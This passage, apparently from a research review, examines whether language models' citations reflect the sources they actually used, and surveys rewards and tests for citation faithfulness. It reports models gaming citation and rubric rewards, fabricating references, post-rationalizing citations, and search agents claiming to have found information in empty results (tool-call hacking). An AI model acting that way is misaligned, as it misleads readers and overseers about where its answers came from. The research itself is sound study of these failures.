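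Its own experiments also suggest that copying does little harm to an answer if the content stays the same. The researchers showed the main judge 404 pairs of answers, where one answer copied a sentence from the passage and the other put the same content in the model's own words. The judge, which was told to treat quoting as neither a merit nor a fault, preferred the copied version 47% of the time. A second judge preferred it 63% of the time.

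The answers from plain GRPO were bad mostly because they left things out. A 14-word answer can't cover much, whether the model copies from a source or uses its own words. Copying also isn't enough for some questions, such as those that require combining several passages or explaining something in simpler terms. ELI5 has many of these.

Copying is most defensible when the answer marks the copied words as a quotation and the reward also requires the answer to be complete. Without quotation marks, readers can't tell which words come from the source, so they lose the main advantage of a quotation. They may also mistake the model's copying for an ability to summarize accurately.

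### Citing too much

If a reward counts citations without checking their content, a model can increase its reward by citing more. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal questions with a reward for the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the response. Citations rose from an average of about one in every 18 responses to three in every five. All the case names that the researchers extracted from a test set passed an automated check of their form, but the check can't determine whether a case exists, so a well-formed invented name would also pass.

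Accuracy on the yes-or-no questions fell from 50% to 7%, mostly because the model stopped giving a final answer. The reward for length probably caused most of this, because responses grew until they reached the 256-token limit, which cut off the final line, where the answer belonged. The experiment is good evidence that models add citations when a reward counts them, but it doesn't show that the extra citations made the model less accurate.

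Ordinary training may have a similar effect. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* compared raw language models with versions trained to act as assistants, none of which had a search system. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the estimated share of the assistants' answers that contained a fabricated citation rose from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations raised it only to about 45%, so the extra length explains only part of the increase.

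The study also included a simple scoring model based only on surface features of the citations, such as their number. It scored the assistant's answer above the raw model's in 86% of pairs, and in 79% of pairs where the numbers of citations differed by at most one. A judge that counts citations without checking them would therefore tend to favour the models that fabricate more.

Even so, the study concludes that reward hacking is a possible but unproven explanation. The assistants may instead have been following the instruction to cite. Most of the overall rise in fabrication also appeared after supervised fine-tuning on examples, before any training against a reward. To settle the question, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes too.

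### Trivially true claims

Some citation rewards give full marks to sentences that need no citation, so a policy could raise its reward by making safe, uninformative statements. In DR Tulu, the research agent described earlier, Shao and colleagues base 60% of the citation reward on the average score of the claims and 40% on whether citations point to retrieved text. Suppose an answer contains nine obvious statements that the judge marks as needing no citation and one claim that cites retrieved but irrelevant text. The obvious statements score 1 each and the badly cited claim scores 0, for an average of 0.9. The citation reward is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.94 out of 1.

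DR Tulu's main reward comes from rubrics, which limits how much a policy could gain by exploiting the citation reward. The developers also turned the citation reward off after 650 training steps, which may explain the later fall in the model's citation scores more simply than a conflict between reward terms.

Rubrics can also be exploited, because they usually list what an answer should contain and rarely mention what it should leave out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a more accurate judge doesn't solve this. Strong judges preferred the trained model to the original when they followed the rubric, but preferred the original when they compared whole answers without it. The trained model had learned to satisfy the listed criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric didn't cover, such as relevance and conciseness.

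*Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes a reward that penalizes padding. The method splits an answer into small units and calculates precision, the share of units that are both necessary and correct. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and coverage, the share of the rubric that the answer covers. For example, an answer that covers the whole rubric but has only five necessary and correct units out of 20 has a precision of 0.25. With equal weights, its reward would be 0.4, compared with 1 if the reward measured only coverage.

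### Prestigious papers that don't fit the question

A reward can also push a model toward famous sources without containing any points for prestige. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, reports a Stanford course project that rewarded Llama-3.1-8B for citing medical papers that exist. The model had no search system and had to recall references from memory. A program looked up each one in two databases of scholarly papers. If $N_v$ of the $N$ references existed and $N_f$ did not, the reward was:

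$$R = \frac{N_v - 2N_f}{N} - 0.1\,u$$

Here $u$ is the share of sentences without a citation. An answer with no references at all earned −1.

After training, the share of fabricated references fell from 85.5% to 76.7%. Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose 31%, from 68 to 89 across 160 answers, while total references rose only 6%. This is probably because models see famous papers more often in their training data and so recall them more reliably. Goyal considers this shift mostly desirable, since landmark papers have had thorough scrutiny.

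But a famous paper can be the wrong one to cite. When asked how cannabidiol, a compound from cannabis, affects liver enzymes, the original model cited a study with exactly that subject in its title. The trained model instead cited better-known research on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. The reward gave no points for relevance, so training didn't encourage the model to find a closer match. The comparison is uncertain, however, because Goyal doesn't say whether the study cited by the original model exists.

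Goyal checked for several kinds of reward hacking and concluded that the improvement was genuine. The model did not repeat the same few references or cram many citations into one sentence. One of the checks Goyal found most convincing is weak, though. It compares the number of references in answers that earned a positive reward, and there were only about three such answers before training and four after. Training also reduced the share of references with a DOI, the standard identifier for papers, from 54% to 14%. Goyal interprets this as greater care, because invented DOIs often led to the wrong paper. But a wrong DOI is also one of the easiest ways for a reader to spot a fabricated reference.

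The reward contained an exploit that the model didn't learn. Apart from the small penalty for uncited sentences, an answer earns more than −1 only if over a third of its references exist. The trained model averaged −1.31, so it could have raised its reward by citing nothing. It kept citing about eight references per answer, perhaps because GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model samples, and it rarely sampled one without references.

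The project used one random seed and only 40 test questions, so the exact numbers may differ in a larger study. A support checker could penalize irrelevant papers, but its errors would affect the reward, and the model could still cite only the papers that favour its claim.

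## Testing whether a model used the source it cites

As the Berlin example showed, an answer looks the same whether the model read a claim in the cited passage or remembered it. Researchers therefore change something in the model's input or internal computation, run the model again and compare the results. If the change moves a citation to a passage that is no better as evidence, the model isn't choosing its citations by evidence alone.

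How a model chooses its citations and where it gets its answers are separate questions, though, and some widely quoted figures blur them.

### Planting words in another passage

The best-known test is in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper that defined citation faithfulness. The test adds a few words from a model's answer to an unrelated passage and checks whether the model then cites that passage. A model that post-rationalizes by matching words should cite it, while a model that chooses passages by their meaning should ignore the added words.

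The researchers used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write cited answers from retrieved documents. For each of 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, the model read five short Wikipedia passages and wrote an answer, attaching citations to phrases of about four tokens. The researchers then copied a cited phrase to the end of another passage, ran the model again and checked whether it now cited that passage for the phrase.

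When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, for example, the model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited passages 1 and 2. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer but also cited the Nixon passage.

| Where the researchers planted the phrase | Runs | Runs where the phrase returned | Runs citing the planted passage | Share of runs where the phrase returned |
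|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random passage | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| A relevant passage the answer had not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| A passage cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The percentages exclude about a third of the 702 runs, because the model's wording changed in those runs and the researchers could no longer compare citations for the same phrase. The 273 citations behind the 57% figure equal 39% of all runs.

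Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the planted words had turned the passages into real evidence. For each of the 273 runs, they gave the model only the planted passage. The model repeated the phrase 57 times, compared with 111 times when given only the passages it had originally cited. This suggests that most of the planted passages did not contain the claim. But the check is rough, because the model usually failed to repeat the phrase even from the passages it had originally cited.

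### A control for the planting test

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They required the model to end each sentence with exactly one citation. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger passage was still there.

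Their main improvement is a control that measures how often the model would cite the passage without the planted words:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{not planted})$$

The control rate is zero for a retrieved passage that the answer hadn't cited, because removing the planted words restores the original input exactly and the model, which always picks its most likely next token, repeats its original answer. The researchers had to measure the control rate for passages swapped in from another question, and found that the model and three others cited such passages in only 17 of 7,625 runs.

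The control makes a large difference for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. If a citation of the passage anywhere in the answer counts, the rate after planting is 79% to 90%, depending on the dataset. But the rate without planting is 100%, because the researchers chose passages that the answer already cited. Planting therefore lowers the rate by 10 to 21 percentage points. The high rate after planting came from how the researchers selected the passages and is not evidence that post-rationalization is very common.

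When they counted only citations attached to the original sentence, the control rate fell to almost zero and planting had an effect of 11 to 20 points. Wallat and colleagues also counted only citations for the phrase itself, so the control doesn't account for their 55%.

Khan and Bhuyan base their main results on retrieved passages that the answer hadn't cited. The base model followed the planted words in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI (questions with many correct answers), 14.8% on HAGRID (information-seeking questions) and 2.9% on the web questions in RAGTruth. They describe the rate for the first three datasets, which use Wikipedia, as roughly one citation in seven, but the combined count is 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. They don't know why the rate on RAGTruth is so much lower, though its passages come from other websites and its answers are longer.

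### Why 57% and one in seven are different measurements

It would be easy to conclude that Qwen cites four times more faithfully than Command R+, but the two tests differ in almost every detail:

| | Wallat and colleagues | Khan and Bhuyan |
|---|---|---|
| Citation format | One or more passages for a short phrase | Exactly one passage for a sentence |
| Planted words | The cited phrase | The four consecutive words with the most characters |
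| Counted as a failure | The model cites the planted passage, perhaps with the original ones | The model cites the planted passage instead of the original one |
| Runs counted | Only those where the phrase returned | All runs |

The citation format probably matters most. Command R+ cited three passages per statement on average, so it could add a fourth and keep the good ones, whereas Qwen had to replace its original citation. Even if both models matched words equally often, Qwen would probably have the lower rate.

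Both figures come from tests that planted words from the answer in other passages. Nobody does this in ordinary use, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. Both papers still describe their results as if they did, and others repeat the claim. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that up to 57% of citations in current systems are post-rationalized, with answers that come from the model's memory. The 57% comes from one condition in a test of one model on one dataset, and the test did not measure whether the answers came from memory.

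### Search agents rewarded for correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether rewarding correct answers makes citations more faithful. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning. All three agents' rewards depend on the final answer, and R-Search's also covers steps in the search, but none covers citations. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model followed the planted words.

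| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ significantly from the base model on any of the four datasets. R-Search did worse than the base model on all four, but only the 3-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant.

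The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven points. On Natural Questions, it could therefore reliably detect an improvement only if an agent halved the base model's rate, and it could have missed a smaller but useful one. Still, the results make it unlikely that training on correct answers solves the problem.

Developers had trained the agents to run several searches, but Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages and allowed no further searching, so differences in searching could not affect the citations. The restriction may have disrupted the agents' usual behaviour. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The agents had also trained on search data that the base model hadn't seen, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement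 learning.

To avoid fixed search results, researchers can let an agent search freely, then save what it finds and vary only the saved material. *CITECHOICE* (2026) does this with a GPT-5.4 agent to study how a document's presentation affects whether the agent cites it. The agent ran up to 15 searches per question, and its answers typically cited six documents.

### What a planting test doesn't prove

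When the model switches its citation to the planted passage, it has chosen a worse citation, but its answer may still have come from a good source. In the Joker example, the model may have read Ledger's name in the passage about Ledger on both runs and cited the wrong passage on the second. In the *Rocky* example, the model kept its original citations, and those passages may well have supplied the name.

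If a model keeps its original citation after a passage is planted, that doesn't prove the citation is faithful either. The model could answer from memory, then read the passages carefully and cite the one that best supports its answer. It would pass every planting test, even though the cited passage played no part in producing the answer.

Some of the moved citations also have an innocent explanation. Khan and Bhuyan told the model to use only the numbered passages, and after planting, the planted passage does contain the words of the answer. The cartoon summary already mentions the Joker, so adding "Heath Ledger plays the" almost completes the claim. This may partly explain why Command R+ cited relevant passages so much more often than random ones, but it can't explain why the model cited a speech by Nixon for the cast of *Rocky*. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this explanation but did not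 check by hand how often it applies. They also always planted the words at the end of a passage, so the position may have affected the results.

### Changing the fact in every passage

The fact-editing test by Abbas and colleagues gives better evidence of where an answer came from. They chose a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, and replaced it with a false one throughout the passages. If the model then repeated the original number, they counted the answer as coming from memory.

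Given passages altered to say that the Seljuk Empire began in 1866, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037 and cited two of them. Given passages altered to say that the first iPhone came out in 1967, it answered 1967, which is false but did come from its source.

Among the answers that gave a clear result, the share that came from memory rose from 1.2% for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% for one with 14 billion. It was 15.7% for a Llama model with 8 billion. In the four larger models, answers from memory included citations about as often as answers from the passages.

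An early version of the test overstated these rates because it changed the text but not the titles. A model could still read "2016" in the title "2016 Summer Olympics". Changing the titles too, and dropping cases where the question contained the date, cut the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The rates also depend on how far the researchers moved the date. The same model relied on memory in 4.6% of cases when they moved it by two to five years, and in 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgement, so the smaller change gives a fairer measure. The 14-billion-parameter model often gave the false date with a warning. For example, it gave 2029 as the year the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, but added that this might be an error in the source. Abbas and colleagues counted such answers as using the passages.

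The test makes the passages contradict the model's memory, which is rare in ordinary use. The 7-billion-parameter model could give 220 of the original answers without any passages, yet it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases. It may still have relied on memory in the original run, when the passages matched what it remembered.

Abbas and colleagues also found that four entailment models were little or no better than chance at distinguishing remembered answers from answers based on the passages. They attribute this to how easily post-rationalized citations agree with the answers. That argument is sound for ordinary answers, but this experiment doesn't demonstrate it, because the passages contained the wrong date and so contradicted the remembered answers. A good support checker should have rejected the citations attached to those answers, but the entailment models missed the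 contradiction.

### Removing passages

Another approach is to remove a passage and measure how much less likely the model becomes to make the claim. *The Deterministic Horizon* writes this score for document $d$ and claim $c$ as:

$$\text{CAS}(d, c) = P(c \mid d \text{ present}) - P(c \mid d \text{ removed})$$

The score can miss a source that the model used if another passage contains the same fact. Suppose two passages give a date, and the model states it with probability 0.95 when it has both passages, 0.93 when it has only one, and 0.40 when it has neither. Each passage scores only 0.02, although together they raise the probability by 0.55.

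Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduce this problem by removing many random combinations. Their method splits the input into sentences and repeatedly deletes a random selection, about half of them on average. Each time, it records the probability $f$ that the model would produce its original statement. It then fits a simple formula:

$$\log\frac{f}{1-f} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

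Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't, and the weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In the example above, about a quarter of the random selections would lack both sources of the date. Before the fitting method shrinks the weights, each source would score about 1.7 on this scale, compared with 0.36 if the researchers removed only one at a time.

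In one example, *ContextCite* scored 98 sentences using 32 runs. It can also identify the sentence a model misread, whereas a support checker would show only that no passage supports the claim. In tests with malicious instructions hidden in the input, *ContextCite* ranked those instructions as the most influential text more than 95% of the time.

Deleting sources can't solve the problem of memory, however. If the model already knows a date, deleting every source may barely lower the probability of its answer, even if the model had read the date in a passage. Abbas and colleagues ran *ContextCite* on answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which their own test had labelled as coming from memory or from the passages. *ContextCite* ranked an answer from memory as less dependent on the passages than an answer based on them 50.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. The sample had only 35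 answers from memory, and *ContextCite* is meant to measure how much each source contributes, which isn't quite the same task as telling the two kinds of answer apart.

### Looking inside the model

Attention weights govern how much information a model draws from each part of its input at each step, so they might show which sources it used. Cohen-Wang and colleagues added up these weights for each sentence and compared the totals with the effects of deleting that sentence. Attention did almost as well as their own method for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. A developer therefore can't assume that attention weights will work for a new model.

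The most accurate signal Abbas and colleagues found compares the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages. On average, it ranked answers from memory correctly about 79% of the time. But it mainly detects whether the model can answer without the passages, and models often follow the passages even when they could answer from memory. At every setting the researchers tried, more than half of the answers it flagged as coming from memory had come from the passages.

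van Dort and Heuss studied how Llama-3.1-8B decides whether to add a citation. They asked for the capital of Uganda, for example, and supplied either the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" or an unrelated fact with the same structure. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured whether it became more likely to start a citation or end the sentence.

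The word "Uganda" in the question had a strong effect, even though the question was identical in both runs. The model had apparently marked the name as one that also appeared in the document. Its internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. Amplifying the parts of the model that promote citing restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely changed the answers. The researchers conclude that citing relies heavily on matching names and can run in parallel with answering.

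This is the most direct evidence so far for post-rationalization as a mechanism, but the task made this result more likely. A matching name was enough to distinguish the useful document from the unrelated one, so the model didn't need a deeper comparison. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produced its answers, which they would need to do to show that the two processes are separate. They don't yet have a method that uses internal evidence to judge an individual citation.

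### Citing during or after writing

Citations that a system adds after writing an answer can't show how it wrote the answer, but they can still be better supported than citations it adds while writing. Saxena and colleagues compared the two approaches, using the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model for nearly every method. On questions from ALCE, the most advanced method that cites after writing included 75% of the reference citations, compared with 37% for the method that cites during writing. Its citation correctness, which combines precision and recall, was also higher, at 42% compared with 21%.

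On FEVER's factual claims, citing during writing was more accurate than citing afterwards (94% against 75%) but included only 27% of the reference citations, compared with 74%. The researchers recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses and citing during writing when precision matters most.

They measured whether the citations were right, not whether the model had used the sources. A hospital that followed their advice might get better references for checking an answer, but it couldn't use those references to tell where the answer came from.

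Citing during writing doesn't reliably provide that information either, since the planting tests found misplaced citations in models that cite this way. It's also unclear whether Command R+ cites during or after writing, because it first writes an answer without citations and then a second version with them. It may be choosing sources for claims it has already made.

### Whether use matters if the passage supports the claim

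As Buchmann and Gurevych argued, a supporting passage lets readers verify a claim even if the model made the claim from memory. Scholars often remember a fact first and look up the reference later, and nobody considers the reference dishonest. Abbas and colleagues go too far in arguing that a passage the model didn't use lacks "confirmatory power". A date the model copied from an encyclopedia has one source, but a date it remembered and the encyclopedia confirms may have two, unless the model learned the date from that same encyclopedia.

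Wallat and colleagues reply that readers who can't judge a legal or medical document can still judge whether the source is reputable, and may infer that the answer came from it, which is false if the citation is unfaithful. This is a fair concern, but these readers most need to know whether the source supports the claim, and a model can misread a source it did use. It is also unclear how many readers take a citation to show where the answer came from. Wallat and colleagues say that only a user study could measure how misleading citations affect trust.

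Whether a model used the source it cites matters most to the people who maintain the system, because they need its answers to change when they correct a source. Worledge and colleagues make the related point that finding a source that contradicts a false claim shows that the claim is wrong, but not why the model made it or how to prevent such errors.

Wallat and colleagues propose that a model should leave out the citation when it answers from memory, or name "model memory" as the source. Leaving it out would be honest, but readers would have no passage to check. A better system would show the supporting passage and state separately that the model answered from memory. The system would have to detect when this had happened, and even the best signal that Abbas and colleagues tested was wrong about more than half of the answers it flagged.

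## Training models to cite the sources they used

A test of whether a model used a source can also serve as a reward. If the model becomes much less likely to make a claim when the cited text is removed, the citation scores well, and training can favour citations like it. Since 2025, researchers have built several rewards on this idea. Some train the model to find the passages its claim depended on, while others train it to write answers that depend on the passages.

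### Removing and keeping the cited sentences

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, adapted the deletion method of *ContextCite* into a reward. Their model reads a context $C$ of numbered sentences and, after each statement $r$ in its answer, lists the sentences $E$ that it cites. The reward combines two measurements. The first removes the cited sentences and measures how far the log-probability of the statement drops. The second keeps only the cited sentences and measures how well the log-probability holds:

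$$\text{drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

$$\text{hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

The reward is their sum, in which the terms for the full context cancel:

$$R = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

Suppose the context has three sentences about George Harrison. One gives his birth date, one gives the release date of *Wonderwall Music*, and one describes the film. With all three, the model states that he was 25 when the album came out with probability 0.80. The other probabilities here are also invented:

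| Cited sentences | Probability with only these | Probability without these | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both dates | 0.76 | 0.08 | 2.30 | −0.05 | 2.25 |
| Birth date | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.08 | −1.39 | 0.69 |
| Film | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.05 | −2.30 | −2.25 |
| All three | 0.80 | 0.08 | 2.30 | 0.00 | 2.30 |

Citing both dates scores far higher than citing one, because the model needs both to work out the age. But citing all three sentences scores slightly higher than citing just the two dates, because the reward does not penalize a sentence that contributes nothing. Chuang and colleagues therefore discarded citations of more than 384 tokens unless they were a single sentence.

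SelfCite starts from LongCite-8B, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that other researchers had trained to cite sentences in long documents. For each statement, it samples ten citations and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the statement. This raised average citation F1 on five datasets from 73.8 to 77.5. The model was then trained on 2,000 questions to prefer the selected citations to its original ones. The trained model scored 77.9 without sampling and 79.1 with it. Its answers were about as accurate as before.

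The model also learned the shortcut in the last row of the table. In one version of the training, its average citation grew from 84 to 153 tokens, and F1 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining documents, fell from 64.1 to 60.5. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the rejected citations when they were shorter than the preferred ones, so that length no longer distinguished the two. F1 then rose to 71.5. The problem partly returned when they trained on 8,000 questions instead of 2,000. Citations then averaged 195 tokens, and F1 was 64.4.

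All of these F1 scores come from GPT-4o's judgements of support. Chuang and colleagues didn't separately test whether the trained model had used the sentences it cited. Their method also can't make a model read more carefully or rely less on memory, because it changes only the citations.

### Rewarding answers that depend on the documents

Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, reward the answer instead of its citations. Their training questions come with labels showing which documents contain the necessary evidence. For each answer $y$, the method removes these supporting documents $D^+$ from the full set $D$ one at a time and finds the removal that makes the answer least likely:

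$$\mathcal{E}(y) = \log p(y \mid D) - \min_{d \in D^+} \log p(y \mid D \setminus \{d\})$$

The reward is $\mathcal{E}(y)/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the answer's length in tokens. If $\mathcal{E}(y)$ is below a threshold, the reward is zero. For example, if removing one document lowers the log-probability of a 100-token answer from −40 to −52, the reward is $12/\sqrt{100}$, or 1.2.

Dividing by $\sqrt{T}$ is a compromise. Without a correction for length, the model learned to repeat itself until it reached the maximum length. When Tan and colleagues divided by $T$ instead, the answers stayed the same length but the model learned much less.

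An answer can depend heavily on a document and still be wrong, so Tan and colleagues also tested a combined reward. They rescaled the likelihood reward from 0 to 1 within each group of answers and multiplied it by correctness. They trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO. The table shows the models' average accuracy in percent on seven benchmarks when they reasoned before answering. The citation reward in the third row is the share of supporting documents that the answer cites.

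| Training | 8 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 81.6 | 80.3 |
| + correctness reward | 83.6 | 83.1 |
| + correctness and citation rewards | 83.9 | 84.2 |
| + likelihood reward | 83.8 | 85.0 |
| + likelihood × correctness | 85.0 | 84.9 |

Two other results give some evidence about whether models use the documents. The PRGB benchmark uses placeholders so that models can't answer from memory. Models trained with the likelihood reward scored 0 to 3.6 points higher on it than those trained with the correctness reward, across both models tested, with and without reasoning. Tan and colleagues also compared accuracy with and without documents. Their final model answered 83.8% of questions correctly with documents and 27.9% without, a gap of 56 points. Qwen's own 30-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model had about the same accuracy without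 documents, but its gap was 43 points.

The trained model therefore benefits more from its documents overall. But neither result shows where a particular answer came from when both the documents and the model's memory contain it. The reward could also encourage copying. Tan and colleagues found that it gives high scores to document numbers and details taken from the text, which are hard to predict without the document. The model could probably raise its reward by including more of these in an answer, even if the conclusion came from memory.

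### Tool-call hacking

Search agents make the problem harder because they can run searches and then ignore the results. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this tool-call hacking in *Proof-of-Use*. The agent earns a high reward by making well-formed search requests and giving correct answers, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the searches return. The paper describes two signs of this behavior: the agent relies on one tool whatever the question, and changing the search results doesn't change its reasoning or answer.

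In this method, every search result has an identifier. After each search, the agent must state whether the results were helpful and, if so, list the identifiers of those it will use. A program gives +1 if this statement is well formed and the identifiers exist, and −1 otherwise. An agent could earn these points by listing identifiers at random, so a second reward tests whether the agent's verdict responds to the evidence.

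Let $q$ be the probability that the agent calls the results helpful. If it said yes, the method replaces the content of the cited results with unrelated text and measures the new probability $q'$. If it said no, the method replaces one result with an invented passage that looks relevant. The reward is:

$$R = \begin{cases} q - q' & \text{if the agent said yes} \\ q' - q & \text{if the agent said no} \end{cases}$$

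An agent whose probability of outputting "helpful" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 after the replacement scores 0.7. To save computation, Ma and colleagues test only one step in each attempt. A third component of the reward scores the final answer. Early in training, this component mostly measures whether the cited results support the answer, and it shifts toward correctness as the agent improves.

Proof-of-Use trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, after the model had learned the format by imitating GPT-5. For comparison, a second agent, DeepResearcher, was trained with the same tools but rewarded only for format and correctness. Across seven benchmarks, a judge model marked an average of 67% of the Proof-of-Use agent's answers as correct, compared with 60% of DeepResearcher's. The rewards may not explain the whole difference, because the two agents also had different initial training.

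DeepResearcher ended up using web search for 95% of its tool calls and opening a web page in only 3%. The Proof-of-Use agent used a wider mix of tools that varied with the task. Adding an irrelevant tool lowered its accuracy on a set of biomedical questions by 1.7 points, compared with 7.1 points for a version of DeepResearcher. These are useful improvements, but they aren't measures of how an agent uses evidence, because an agent that relies on a single search tool may still read the results carefully.

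Ma and colleagues came closest to testing whether the agents used their sources when they replaced the search results with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information, while the Proof-of-Use agent marked the results as unhelpful and tried another tool. Ma and colleagues say this pattern was consistent, but they show only one example and give no rates. The test also closely resembles the replacements used in training, so it doesn't show how the Proof-of-Use agent would handle subtler changes.

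The reward also has a more basic limit, which is that it tests the agent's judgment of the results, not its answer. An agent could learn to recognize relevant passages and cite them correctly, yet still answer from memory.

### Checking a declared source

Other rewards leave the evidence unchanged. *SOAR* has the agent declare whether its answer comes from "internal" or "external" information. At each search, the system retrieves documents and separately prompts the model to list what it remembers about the query. The agent sees both lists. It receives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.2 for the right format, and 0.1 if its answer matches the list it declared as its source.

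In one example, the agent is asked which of two films came out first. Search-R1, a search agent rewarded for correct answers, found the date of only one film and made up the year 1978 for the other. The SOAR agent detected that a date was missing and searched again.

Qwen2.5 models trained with SOAR had an average accuracy on seven benchmarks of 41.4% with 3 billion parameters and 44.8% with 7 billion, compared with 37.2% and 41.5% for Search-R1. The researchers also used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether the agents' reasoning or answers depended on the information supplied. The share that did not, which they call evidence fabrication, was 4.1% with SOAR and 16.1% with Search-R1 for the smaller model. Humans agreed with 197 of 200 of the judge's decisions.

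That drop is weaker evidence about the use of documents than it seems. In SOAR, the supplied information includes the model's own recollections, so an answer from memory may count as grounded once the model writes the memory down. Showing the two lists without rewarding a match already lowered the rate to 6.8%. And if a fact appears in both lists, the agent earns the match reward whichever source it declares.

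Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, reward reasoning that follows from the search results. Their method, VERITAS, adds two small terms to the reward for a correct answer:

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{reasoning}} + 0.02\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

For $R_{\text{reasoning}}$, a judge model decides whether the agent's reasoning after each search draws on what the search returned. For $R_{\text{answer}}$, a program checks whether the final answer appears in the last piece of reasoning.

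They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO. Adding only the reasoning term raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 43.1% to 44.7%, and raised the share of reasoning steps that drew on the search results from 61% to 70%. Adding the answer term as well did not raise accuracy further. The same judge model supplied the reward and the reported scores, so the scores measure the same signal the agent was trained on. An agent that had already memorized a fact could also pass by restating it from the search results.

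Xu, Wu and colleagues introduced these terms only after the first pass through the training data. When they used the reasoning term from the start, its score rose further, to 77%, but accuracy was only 43.3%. They call this reward hacking, but the evidence is thin, because 43.3% is no worse than the accuracy from training on correctness alone. The early reward may instead have kept the model from exploring other ways of searching.

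### Saying that a claim comes from memory

Wallat and colleagues suggested that a model could also indicate when it answers from memory. Shen, Zhou and colleagues trained models to do this in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (2025). Their models can cite either an exact quotation from a document or a statement from their own memory, with a confidence score.

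In one example, the model has to name the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed. A document gives the place of signing as Maastricht, in the Netherlands, but doesn't name the capital. The model quotes the document for the country and cites its own memory, with a confidence of 0.8, for the capital, Amsterdam.

Shen and colleagues have the model write several passages from memory, then set the target confidence to the fraction that contain the right answer. If four out of five do, the target is 0.8. The model learns, without reinforcement learning, to imitate example answers that GPT-4o writes in the required format, with extra weight on the references, citation markers and confidence scores.

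The method helped even when no retrieved document contained the answer but the model knew it. On these questions, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered 62% correctly after training, compared with 49% when it was only prompted to use the same format. Its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 11 points on average after training, compared with 13 points with the prompt.

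The labels are sometimes wrong, however, because the models rewrote a retrieved document and presented it as their own knowledge. Shen and colleagues used questions that the models couldn't answer without documents to estimate how often this happened. Training lowered the rate from 14.3% to 5.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model, but only from 11.1% to 10.5% for the 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers chose not to penalize these rewrites because a good one may be more useful to readers. But presenting a rewrite as the model's own knowledge also hides a document that readers could have checked.

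Shen and colleagues did not measure the opposite error, citing a document for a remembered fact. Their 8-billion-parameter model favoured documents both when it had no knowledge relevant to the question and when it had a lot, so a citation to a document is weak evidence of whether the model also used its memory.

### Remembered, repeated and misread passages

None of these papers reports the planting or fact-editing tests from the previous section, which could show whether the trained models rely more on the sources they cite. But we can work out how each reward treats some difficult cases.

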